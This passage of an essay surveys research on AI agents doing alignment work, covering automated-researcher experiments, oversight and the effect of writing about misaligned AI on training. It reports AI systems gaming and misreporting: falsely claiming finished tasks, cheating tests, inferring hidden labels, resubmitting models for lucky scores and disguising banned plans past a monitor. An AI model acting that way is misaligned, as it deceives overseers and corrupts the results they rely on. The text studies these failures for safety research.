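Given the notebook version, an AI system would have been trying to prove a false statement. A good system would probably have found the counterexample, but a less careful one might have assumed, without saying so, that all the stakes were equal. Finding the mistake took one more example and was the slowest part of the rewriting.

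### Compressing a body of research

Records like this become a problem if AI systems write thousands of them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent should periodically replace a body of research with a compactification, a small number of newly written papers that capture what the research established. A separate agent then reads only the new papers and tries to predict the conclusions of the originals. The better it predicts, the higher the compactification scores, and developers could train agents to raise the score. People would then have a few papers to check instead of a few thousand. They would also have fewer pieces of evidence to combine, and so fewer chances to count the same hidden assumption twice.

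A sensible score would account for what the second agent can guess without help. If a body of research reaches 200 conclusions, and the agent gets 120 right before reading the new papers and 180 after, the papers have supplied 60 of the 80 conclusions it would have missed.

The idea is untested. The score measures agreement with the original research, including any mistakes in it, which is a problem for theory. It would also reward leaving out failed attempts unless someone counted "this definition didn't work, for this reason" among the conclusions. And because an AI reader determines the score, training might favour papers that are informative to another AI but unreadable to people, so human readers would have to score them too.

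### Writing about misaligned AI

Much alignment research describes AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown, and models train on it. In Demski's 2025 post, a colleague worries about future AI systems reading what safety researchers publish. Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test of one version of this worry, that models learn to behave the way people describe AI behaving.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the same kind of data, changing only what it contained about AI. One model saw ordinary web text. For a second, they filtered out most discussion of AI. The other two saw ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations chose either badly or well. The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. On the 2,671 questions that resembled the artificial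 documents, the models chose the misaligned option this often before any further training:

| Training text | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| With extra stories of misaligned AI | 51% |
| With extra stories of aligned AI | 9% |

On the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks the artificial documents did not cover, extra stories of aligned AI cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while extra stories of misaligned AI made no difference.

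Developers then normally train a model to be a helpful assistant. In the main experiment, the harm from the extra misaligned stories did not last through this stage, and the model trained on them chose badly less often than the ordinary one. The harm did last in a variant that added these stories only late in training. The benefit of the aligned stories lasted in the main experiment. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on them chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

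The models were small, and the questions were single multiple-choice scenarios, which give little evidence of what an agent does over days of work. Filtering removed science fiction and general discussion of AI along with safety research, so the study doesn't show how much safety research contributed, let alone agent foundations. The 2% result from Baines and colleagues suggests that later training could undo effects like these, including the good ones.

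None of this is a strong reason for theorists to stop publishing. Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad text, and the most effective documents often described an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it. Tice and colleagues are more cautious about detailed descriptions of how people monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. Researchers can keep these details out of public text and supply them in prompts to the systems that need them.

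### Unreviewed AI text

AI systems can also fill the record with bad research. Writing a paper has become much easier, but reading one carefully has not. The former trader who had Claude summarise the safety literature thought many of the nearly 4,000 papers, probably most, were not substantive, and people wrote most of those.

Agents' reports on their own work are a particular problem, because a record of failed attempts is useful only if it is true. Bowkis and colleagues cite evaluations from spring 2026 in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. An agent that behaves like this might record that it had ruled out a definition when it had only run out of time. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that once agents invent their own measures of success, a flaw in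 one measure will spread to all the research that relies on it.

Nobody seems to have measured how much this has already damaged the alignment literature. The chatbot's collection includes forum posts only if readers have scored them above a minimum, which helps as long as those readers are paying attention. Within a project, a theorist can do better by marking who or what wrote each entry and whether anyone checked it. The explanation beside a Lean proof needs this label too, although the proof itself does not.

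### Will better models need any of this?

AI systems may not need much special formatting to use alignment research. In *Maths with Claude*, a researcher describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 some old, incomplete draft notes. Claude found several typos, including an inequality sign that pointed the wrong way, and helped close a gap in a proof. Passages needed to be self-contained largely because earlier systems could look at only a few fragments at a time. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens, so an agent using it could now read all 89 million tokens of the 2022 dataset for about $700. Anthropic's automated researchers have also compiled a literature survey for themselves.

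A commenter under *Anti-Slop Interventions?* made a similar point about slop, which they thought came mostly from less capable AI. If so, badly written notes may be less of a problem for more capable models, and a theorist who spent this year tagging paragraphs for a search engine would have wasted that time.

Even a more capable AI system can't recover what nobody wrote down. It might work out for itself why a definition fails, but not that, say, three people spent 2019 on that definition and abandoned it over an example they never published, or which of two readings of a question its author cared about. People also have to read the record to judge what an AI system has done with it, and they aren't getting better at reading messy notes as AI systems are.

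Bowkis and colleagues propose a test that could show how much the extra effort is worth. Researchers would take the documents, meeting notes and code from a finished project and compare how well agents and people continue the work. Running the test once with the raw notes and once with an edited record would show what the editing added. The project would have to have finished after the model's training data ends, or the agents might remember the answer.

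## Experiments that give automated researchers a human starting point

Nobody seems to have run the comparison that Bowkis and colleagues propose, but researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme have twice run similar experiments. They gave some teams of AI agents a direction to start from and let other teams choose their own. The teams given a direction did better in the April 2026 study, but no better in a larger study in August that used ideas from experienced human researchers.

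### Nine agents with different directions

Researchers study on a small scale how people might train AI more capable than themselves. They have a weak model label training examples, often wrongly, and train a stronger model on those labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents look for training methods that bring out more of the stronger model's ability.

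A method's score is the share it recovers of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the stronger model would reach after training on correct labels. If those accuracies are 60% and 80%, a method that gets the stronger model to 65% scores 0.25. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in another five days, for about $18,000.

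The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. They also ran nine agents without starting points. Those agents soon settled on a few similar approaches, and their best score rose more slowly and ended lower than the other team's, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that it was still almost three times the human score. The researchers ran only one team of each kind, so luck could explain some of the difference.

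In smaller development runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Agents that worked from this pool did much worse than agents given vague directions. Many of the ideas sounded principled but failed in practice, and the agents kept using computing power on them that they would otherwise have moved elsewhere after the first bad results. Claude wrote the ideas, so this is weak evidence about ideas from people.

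Besides proposing research directions, people chose the problem, defined the score, built the datasets, removed patterns that might give the answers away, and provided working code for the earlier methods. Clark's claim in Import AI (2026) that proposing directions was the only meaningful human role therefore seems too strong. People also had to notice and disqualify results from agents that scored well without solving the problem, in ways the researchers had not predicted. On the mathematics data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. Agents also worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

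The researchers were also not especially good at judging directions, as agents succeeded in many that the researchers had expected to fail. One method that scored 0.93 starts with Burns and colleagues' search for a truth-like signal, which had not solved the problem of learning what an AI knows but was still useful as part of another method.

The agents' best method also worked on new data, with scores of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's training systems, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

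### Ten alignment failures

In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten alignment failures. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals). The agents worked on one failure at a time, in an openly available model with two to seven billion parameters.

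Four agents first surveyed the literature on the failure. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate Claude monitor read the code and blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. The agents shared their scores and code, then started on the next method.

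Each failure had three to five public benchmarks for the agents to improve on. For a benchmark b, Chen and colleagues calculated

closed(b) = (score(b) − baseline(b)) / (1 − baseline(b)),

where the baseline is the model's score before the agents trained it and 1 is a perfect score. For example, the model began at 0.577 on one hallucination benchmark, so a method that raised it to 0.746 would close 40% of the gap.

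A method's overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalises methods that neglect any one benchmark. Fractions of 80%, 80% and 10% have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If the model shows no improvement on one of the benchmarks, the method scores zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

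| Failure | Gap closed by the best method | Human ideas collected |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 5 |
| Deception | 82% | 6 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 3 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 7 |
| Social bias | 60% | 4 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 0 |
| Power seeking | 41% | 1 |
| Hallucination | 40% | 0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 0 |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 4 |

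For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In open-ended conversations with an AI auditor, the trained models behaved better than the originals on almost every failure. But instruction-following got worse in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The disqualification rule didn't catch this because it applied only to drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

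In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours making training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its best attempt used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Those figures cover only the ten failures, and nobody checked whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

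Chen and colleagues used a Claude-based monitor to check all 1,601 records of the agents' work for cheating, and excluded the 39 (2.4%) in which it confirmed any. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent had imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight it had tried to disguise a banned plan, with some records showing more than one of these behaviors. Because the agents were also Claude, the monitor may have missed cheating that neither it nor they recognized.

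### Thirty human ideas

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers $150 an hour to propose training methods. Each had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so a team of five cost about $960 for 48 hours, not counting the graphics processors. A human idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200.

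The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the failures, no human idea scored above zero while passing the checks on general ability. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it was luck.

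In the more relevant experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the agents one human idea in each of 30 new runs and told them to implement it faithfully and then improve on it. The agents could draw on other work, and could drop the idea if something else clearly did better after a fair trial. Another 30 runs covered the same failures and models without a human idea. The two groups reached similar scores. The paper plots the scores as two curves with 95% intervals but doesn't give a number for the gap.

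Chen and colleagues then tested whether several different ideas would help more than one. They ran 21 teams on jailbreaks. Seven teams got no human idea, seven got one idea shared by all five agents, and seven got a different idea for each agent. The three average scores stayed within one another's 95% intervals throughout, and the teams with no human idea finished with the highest average.

The agents didn't stay with their different ideas for long. Chen and colleagues sorted every proposed method into eight families and measured the spread with Shannon entropy, which is three bits when all eight families are equally common. Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits, or about 3.7 equally common families, and teams with one shared idea began at 1.5 bits, or about 2.8. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits,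 with nearly every method coming from one family.

Experiments of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. If final scores had, for illustration, a standard deviation of 15 points across runs, 30 runs in each group would measure the difference to within about 8 points, and seven runs in each group to within about 16. Even a small benefit might be worth having, since it would apply to everything the AI did afterwards.

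### What the agents already had

Chen and colleagues say that their experiment does not test whether human ideas help, because both groups of agents read the same literature. People wrote most of that literature, and the agents relied on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods took the same approach as a single 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another.

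The agents' best method for deception used the same core mechanism as the best human idea. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure, and both cited the same earlier paper on this kind of training. So the experiment measured what one more idea adds to years of published research. Another idea may add close to nothing for sycophancy, but agent foundations has much less published research to start from.

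Chen and colleagues ran two sycophancy teams without internet access, one with the literature survey and one without it. The team with the survey closed 29.4% of the gap, and the other closed 20.7%. But each figure comes from a single run, and a team with both the survey and the internet closed only 23.3%, so the results probably vary by several points from run to run. Claude's pretraining also included much of the literature, and this kind of test can't remove that knowledge.

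Every failure also came with benchmarks, so people had already decided what counts as deception or sycophancy and how to measure it. Those decisions mattered a great deal. When a team had only one benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but made the model worse on another and barely changed the model's score on a third. Nobody has a benchmark for how good a definition of agency is, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

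It isn't clear why directions helped in April but not in August. The April directions were vague, and their main effect was to keep the agents from all trying the same thing. The August agents began with a shared survey of the literature, which may already have partly prevented this. They also ran on a newer model, and varied methods didn't seem to help them, since their scores kept rising as their methods became less varied. The April result may also have been partly luck.

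Chen and colleagues did get agents to use more unusual methods by rerunning two failures with an AI judge that rejected any method it found too predictable. The best score on sycophancy rose from 23% to 34%, while power seeking stayed at 41%. In the AI auditor's conversations, however, the unusual method was much safer on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Again, there was one run of each.

### Research questions without a score

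Most research has no number to maximise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to understand and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect changes in the data going into a prediction model for tables. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for graphics processors. The researchers behind the unpublished papers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, then graded the agents' papers as they would for a leading AI conference.

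The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including repairing broken machines and running hundreds of experiments. The authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ones.

The agents ran into trouble when their hypotheses failed. They tested the hypotheses on small datasets, many artificial or hand-picked, and gave up on them quickly. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that the detector it was looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called this conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers kept telling both agents that their drafts weren't good enough, and the agents responded by adding caveats.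 Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000.

Kirgis and colleagues reran the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up its budget in just over two days. It failed in much the same ways, although it found realistic data. Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. They had also already answered the questions their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

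If these two cases are typical, giving the agents a human's opening idea would have added little, because they came up with similar ideas on their own. They needed help deciding whether a failed test meant the idea was wrong or the test was poor. A record of why earlier attempts failed, and of what a fair test would have been, might provide some of that help. Neither Anthropic study tested this.

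The two kinds of experiment also suggest different answers to Segerie's worry that flawed theory could entrench bad ideas in future AI systems. Chen and colleagues' agents moved away from their starting ideas within a day or so because they could see from their scores what worked better. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no such score, and neither started over even after repeated rejections. Theoretical research also lacks such a score, so a misleading definition would probably do more damage there than in scored experiments.

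In the forum thread *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a theorist who works with David Lorell wrote in March 2026 that Lorell tried to hand something to a language model at least once a day. By this account, the models were best at finding relevant known facts. They could often write useful code from known pieces and occasionally finished a proof that was conceptually simple but technically dense. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense.

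A later commenter in the same thread asked whether Fable and Sol were any different. Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof suggests that a newer model can get much further when a person supplies the approach. But mathematicians had agreed since 1859 on the statement he was trying to prove, while the theorists in the thread are mostly still looking for a statement to prove.

### How to test this on theory

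An experiment on theory would have to give foundational work to some agents and withhold it from others. The main difficulty is that models have already read most of what theorists have published. Developers could train a model without certain work, as Tice and colleagues did with writing about AI, but a model as small as theirs could not do the research, and training a large one this way would be extremely expensive. It would be easier to use work that no model has seen. Theorists could spend a year on a definition and its first theorems and keep them private until the experiment ended.

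Other theorists would first list properties that any good solution should have, in ordinary mathematical terms that favour nobody's definition. The experimenters would then give the problem, the list and the same published literature to many identical teams of agents, in four groups:

- Some teams would get nothing else.
- Some would get the private definition and its theorems.
- Some would get the theorists' failed attempts and the reasons they failed, but not the definition.
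- Some would get a plausible definition that the theorists had tried and abandoned, without being told so.

Lean could count how many of the listed properties each team proved. Theorists not involved in the private work would grade the teams' definitions without knowing which group they came from. The agents would have to work offline so they couldn't look anything up.

Logical uncertainty would have been an ideal subject before 2016. If nobody had published the logical induction criterion, experimenters could now measure how many of the 17 listed properties agents achieved without it, and how long the agents took to find it.

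That delay is the most useful thing to measure, because a good formulation helps little if the AI would soon have found it on its own. The teams given the abandoned definition would show how long agents take to drop a bad one.

Ten teams in each group would be too few to tell whether the private work helps. Suppose five of ten teams found a good definition without it and nine of ten found one with it. Even if the work made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in seven. Running thirty teams in each of the four groups, with five agents per team for 48 hours, would cost about $115,000 at the August study's prices. Paying the theorists to do the private work and grade the results would probably cost more.

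Someone could run a cheaper version now, using theory papers that appeared after a model's training data ends. Because those papers are finished, they would show less about how agents use partial results, but the experimenters could choose from dozens of topics instead of committing to one. They could also repeat the experiment with each new generation of models. If the private work helped less each time, that would be good evidence that AI is making early work redundant, and it would give theorists some idea of how quickly.

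## Whether overseers must understand the theory themselves

In an experiment like that one, theorists who know the subject would grade the agents' definitions. If AI systems come to do most alignment research, people will have to do the same grading on real work, because a company will want to know whether it can rely on the results. Good tools and a general grasp of the field might be enough for these overseers. If they need to understand the theory in detail, somebody has to learn it beforehand, because an AI that proves theorems fifty times faster than people won't speed up human learning to match.

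### The client in the sketch

John Wentworth made the case for learning it in March 2023, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*. He starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains at length that nobody can draw them, and the client concludes that it must be possible in principle. Wentworth thinks that people who hand alignment to AI will be in the client's position. His argument has four premises:

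1. A client who does not understand a field asks for the wrong thing, or for something incoherent, and misreads the answer.
2. The client also can't tell a good expert from a bad one. With AI, the choice is which behaviour to train or prompt for, and a rater who can't recognise expert reasoning can't reliably reward it.
3. When the work goes wrong, the client usually doesn't notice.
4. People who don't notice a failure can't fix it by trying again.

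If so, the overseers' ignorance is the main limit on what they can hand over. Fine-tuning a model on alignment research, or having copies of it talk to each other, might produce a better expert, but the client would still know as little as before. Wentworth therefore advises anyone who hopes to outsource alignment to become more expert in its hard parts now, because people will most need AI's help with those and will have to know what to ask.

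Wentworth's example dates from a time when many language models just continued a user's text. Someone asks such a model whether people will be happy with the outcome of an action it has proposed, and it writes whatever usually follows a question like that on the internet. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss decides to trust the answer. The answer has nothing to do with what the action would do, even though nobody lied and no tool failed. Wentworth thought at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment would see this mistake, and he expected the real ones to be subtler.

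Better tools would help a little. Wentworth recalls that pilots of one aircraft, he thinks the B-52 bomber, kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land because its lever looked just like the flap lever beside it. A small rubber wheel on the lever solved the problem. But whoever added the wheel already knew what mistake the pilots were making, and someone designing tools for alignment overseers would also need to know what mistakes the overseers make.

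Wentworth doesn't think overseers have to understand everything, since overseers who know somewhat more are usually somewhat better at the job. Suppose a reviewer has a 10% chance of noticing a certain flaw each time she examines a theory. If those chances are independent, she has an 88% chance of finding it within twenty examinations, whereas a reviewer with no chance of noticing it will never find it. The chances won't be independent, though, if a reviewer misses the flaw for the same reason every time.

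### Is checking easier than producing?

A review published with the essay gives the usual reply that people can recognise a good idea more easily than they can have one. If that were mostly false, people would never accept arguments on their merits, and someone who had solved alignment would convince no more people than someone who hadn't. Leike has relied on the same principle since 2022, and told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that it holds for a lot of tasks, including alignment research.

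Even if checking a theory is easier than producing one, checking may not be reliable enough. Suppose a reviewer accepts every sound paper and rejects 95% of the unsound ones, which would make her far better at checking theories than anyone is at producing them. If an AI system gives her 1,000 papers and 100 are sound, she accepts those and 45 unsound ones, so nearly a third of what she accepts is wrong. If only 10 are sound, about five-sixths of what she accepts is wrong. Asking an AI for a million ideas and keeping the best works only if the rate at which the reviewer accepts bad ideas is small compared with the share of good ideas.

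The review considers training AI to explain its work in whatever way helps its audience most. It objects that people could check the explanations only on subjects they already understand, and would have to hope that the AI explained alignment research equally well. A reckless company might also consult its AI about alignment and then carry out a reckless plan it suggested. The review concludes that outsourcing could help a sufficiently cautious organisation that moves one step at a time, but that an incautious one really would resemble the client in the sketch.

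Wentworth's argument also seems too strong, since people routinely rely on experts they can't judge. Few airline passengers could check the design of a wing, so they trust regulators, rival engineers who would be glad to find a mistake, and planes' safety record. All of these reveal failures to people who don't understand the work. AI much smarter than people has no safety record, and the first bad failure might do too much damage for people to learn from it. That leaves rival experts as a check. A company's leaders may not need to know the theory if they can find several theorists who do and who criticise each other openly, although the leaders still have to decide whom to believe.

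### Training AI to seek the truth

Joshua Clymer argues in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025) that people can train an AI to investigate well without knowing the answers themselves. He concedes that grading research may be only slightly easier than producing it. For example, many people who read both sides of a 2021 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about how quickly AI would take off still didn't know who was right.

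Clymer would have graders judge how an agent changes its mind, rewarding it for responding sensibly to evidence and identifying the important uncertainties. To stop agents from learning to agree with the graders, developers would choose questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. They would train several agents under slightly different conditions and let them debate the questions that matter. Developers could then test the method by training agents on data from before 2020 and checking whether the agents forecast later events, or rediscover later results, better than people did.

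This works only if good habits learned on questions that people can grade carry over to questions they can't. Clymer expects them to if the agents start out and remain free of serious misalignment, meaning that they do their jobs about as earnestly as people do. An agent that really wants approval will seek the truth only as far as its graders can check. His plan therefore requires overseers to understand the agents rather than the research.

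One commenter on the post thought Clymer had taken "slop" to mean merely bad work, when the worry is about work whose flaws are hard to see. Clymer answered that agents would catch subtle mistakes too, provided human graders caught them during training. That is more reassuring for subjects in which people do catch them. Another commenter said that an agent can probably tell whether people know how to grade the question it is working on, and that hiding enough knowledge to prevent this might make it a much worse researcher.

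A third exchange was about what people want the AI for. One commenter thought that agents with no interesting ideas could still speed up safety research five- to tenfold if they could reliably do a week's machine-learning work on their own, and that using them this way takes much less trust than deferring to them. The reply was that solving alignment requires a person to reach a deep understanding of intelligence and agency, and that this probably doesn't consist mostly of week-long programming tasks. The reply seems right for agent foundations, where experiments may help someone understand what an agent is, but running them faster isn't enough.

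### Judging the work or the worker

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it, and notes that people nearly always do some of both. For example, someone reading a string theory textbook written by professors can check the chapters or look into who wrote them and how. A researcher who reads a colleague's paper usually knows that the colleague was trying to get it right. She has much less reason to assume this of an AI system, so she has to read the same paper more sceptically if an AI wrote it. Human experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, so it isn't obvious whose standard an AI should meet.

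Carlsmith doubts that scalable oversight would let a crowd of people with no physics training evaluate new work in string theory, however finely the task was divided. String theorists might be equally unable to evaluate the work of AI systems far more capable than they are. He is more hopeful about overseeing AI that is about as good as the best human experts, which is the level that interests him.

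Researchers can evaluate the process by studying how an AI's behaviour on tasks they can check carries over to tasks they can't, and by looking inside the model. They might also train an AI to imitate a researcher they trust, whom Carlsmith calls Bob, until they would rely on it wherever they would rely on Bob. Nobody knows whether this would work, or whether Bob has written enough to train the AI on.

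Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. Most science has no such number, but people can run another experiment or check the mathematics, and they have a good record of eventually agreeing. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue, and they never see the answer. Philosophers and political thinkers have disagreed for centuries under these conditions. Carlsmith counts much of alignment theory as conceptual, including attempts to understand agency better and to formalize important ideas.

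Whether research is conceptual in this sense depends on how people can test it, not on how much thinking it took. Relativity took a great deal of thought, but it made predictions that people could test. A commenter on the essay replied that ordinary science depends on conceptual judgement more than this suggests. The commenter had looked up how long brain cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals and found two figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating both experiments would have confirmed both figures. According to the commenter, one experiment had measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between the cells, on the false assumption that this was the same as how quickly the cells reabsorbed it.

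Carlsmith answered that people could test that explanation once an AI had suggested it. The commenter agreed that a person can usually check a missing idea if an AI points it out. But if the AI reports that nothing is missing, the person has no specific idea to check, and language models already give such reports when they flatter a user's flawed theory. This seems to me a serious gap in the principle that checking is easy. Overseers can judge each objection an AI raises, but only someone who knows the subject has much chance of noticing the ones it didn't raise.

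Carlsmith would automate experimental research first and use it to test ways of overseeing the rest of alignment research. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first expert-level AI researcher without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But he expects to need such advances on the way to safe superintelligence, so his plan still requires overseers who understand the theory, though a little later.

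### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues think human review will catch AI mistakes less often than human mistakes. Training an AI on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Some of those will be mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers won't look for them. For example, an agent testing another model for scheming might name the file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model. Reviewers will also have far more to read. Eventually a solution may depend on concepts that people can't understand, however carefully they read.

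Bowkis and colleagues also worry about combining results that are individually correct. Suppose ten papers each report that a new model passed a test for scheming, and all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, assume that an honest model always passes such a test, a scheming one passes half the time, and the initial probability of scheming was 50%. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce that probability to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model passes every time, the probability after ten passes is about 9%. A thousand more papers built on the same theory would barely change it.

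An overseer who understands the theory could notice when ten papers all depend on it and ask for a test that doesn't. She would still read a thousand papers no faster than anyone else, and she might not understand a solution built on unfamiliar concepts, though she could probably follow it further than others. Understanding the theory therefore helps most when many results depend on a few ideas, which is common in theoretical work.

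Researchers could measure how much understanding the theory helps overseers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that only experts can judge unaided, and comparing the experts' verdicts with those that non-experts reach using different kinds of AI assistance. They also suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team, with its own agents, looks for them. If people who barely knew the theory caught nearly as many errors as theorists did, that would undermine Wentworth's argument.

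Leike is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He still wants people to aim for an AI researcher about as good as they are, and he writes that they will be able to understand its work because alignment research is their own field. This answers Wentworth only if the overseers are already experts. Leike's team presumably has plenty of such experts for experiments on language models, but nobody can count on the same team to spot a bad definition of agency.

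Leike also reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its scalable oversight research concentrated on them for much of 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they had reliable answers didn't benefit from careful reasoning. He expects to get around the problem by making alignment research measurable, and by having models try many ideas, including dull ones, and then replicate the interesting results. His team spends only a small part of its time on decisions that need research taste. Theorists looking for a definition spend most of their time on such decisions, so this approach helps them much less.

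A commenter doubted that anyone could set such decisions apart, because an agent that writes code for an experiment makes dozens of small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. The commenter added that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, while copies of one model may make the same ones. Leike replied that most of these small judgements don't matter much, and that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time and can adjust their prompts when they see a mistake recur.

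### Knowing that and knowing why

In his post *Even more on AI and math*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes receiving a proof of this kind. In 2015 he posed two open problems in theoretical computer science, and none of the people he gave them to over the years solved either one. When he tried ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, it made only partial progress. His colleague Ryan O'Donnell then got a solution to one of the problems from the same model on the first attempt, in nearly an hour. O'Donnell works in a different area, but he had suggested that the model first try to prove the problem NP-hard, which roughly means that no fast method is likely to solve every case. The other problem remained unsolved.

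The proof ran to more than seven pages. Conitzer found it well written on the surface, but he couldn't see the idea behind it or keep all its notation in his head, even though it was in his own research area. He and O'Donnell both asked the AI to look for faults, partly by working through many examples, and it found none. Conitzer suspected the proof was correct but decided it would be easier to prove the result himself. Helped by knowing which way the answer went, he proved a slightly stronger result in two pages.

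Conitzer writes that a proof has two purposes, to make sure that a statement is true and to show people why. For most of history, the best way to be sure a statement was true was to understand why. Computers let people be sure without understanding, and the computer-aided proof that four colours are enough for any map made many mathematicians uncomfortable. He expects AI to produce many proofs that people trust without understanding, if only because they don't have time to read them.

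People can often use a result without understanding why it is true. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems now hold whether or not anybody understands Alpöge's proof. An alignment theorist can likewise use a lemma that Lean has checked, as long as somebody has read its statement carefully.

Overseers need to understand why a theorem holds when they want to apply it to something that doesn't quite meet its conditions, and real AI systems never quite meet them. Someone who knows only that the off-switch theorem has been proved might apply it to an ordinary user, but understanding the proof would show them that the guarantee depends on a person who never errs.

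Knowing why a result holds also helps when a definition has to change. Logical inductors have many of their properties because a trader could otherwise make unlimited money. If a theorist wants a version that allows fewer kinds of trader, she can check which properties depended on the traders she removed. Someone with only a list of proven properties would have to start again, or have the AI do so and trust its choice of definition.

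Encouragingly, an explanation can be much shorter than the proof. Conitzer could sketch his argument in a page. Even if a proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 250,000 pages, a few pages might be enough to explain why it is true. Conitzer suggests training AI to write proofs that people find easier to follow. But Lean can't check whether a short explanation gives the real reason a long proof works, so a person who knows the subject would have to judge it.

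### How people gain and lose fluency

Conitzer doubts that he could have found his own proof if he hadn't spent years proving related results when he was younger. He asks whether he would have done that if he could have pressed a button and waited an hour for the answer. Several recent studies are relevant to this question, although none involved people learning research-level theory.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a software library they had never used. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request, but they didn't finish significantly faster. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the study. The gap was largest on questions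 about finding errors in code, the skill closest to what an overseer does.

Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched every participant's screen recording and identified six ways of working with it. In three of them, people stayed mentally engaged, for example by asking only conceptual questions, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%, compared with 24% to 39% in the other three. The best scores came from people who had the AI generate code and then made sure they understood it. But each group had only about four people, who chose their own way of working, so the more curious or able programmers may have worked differently.

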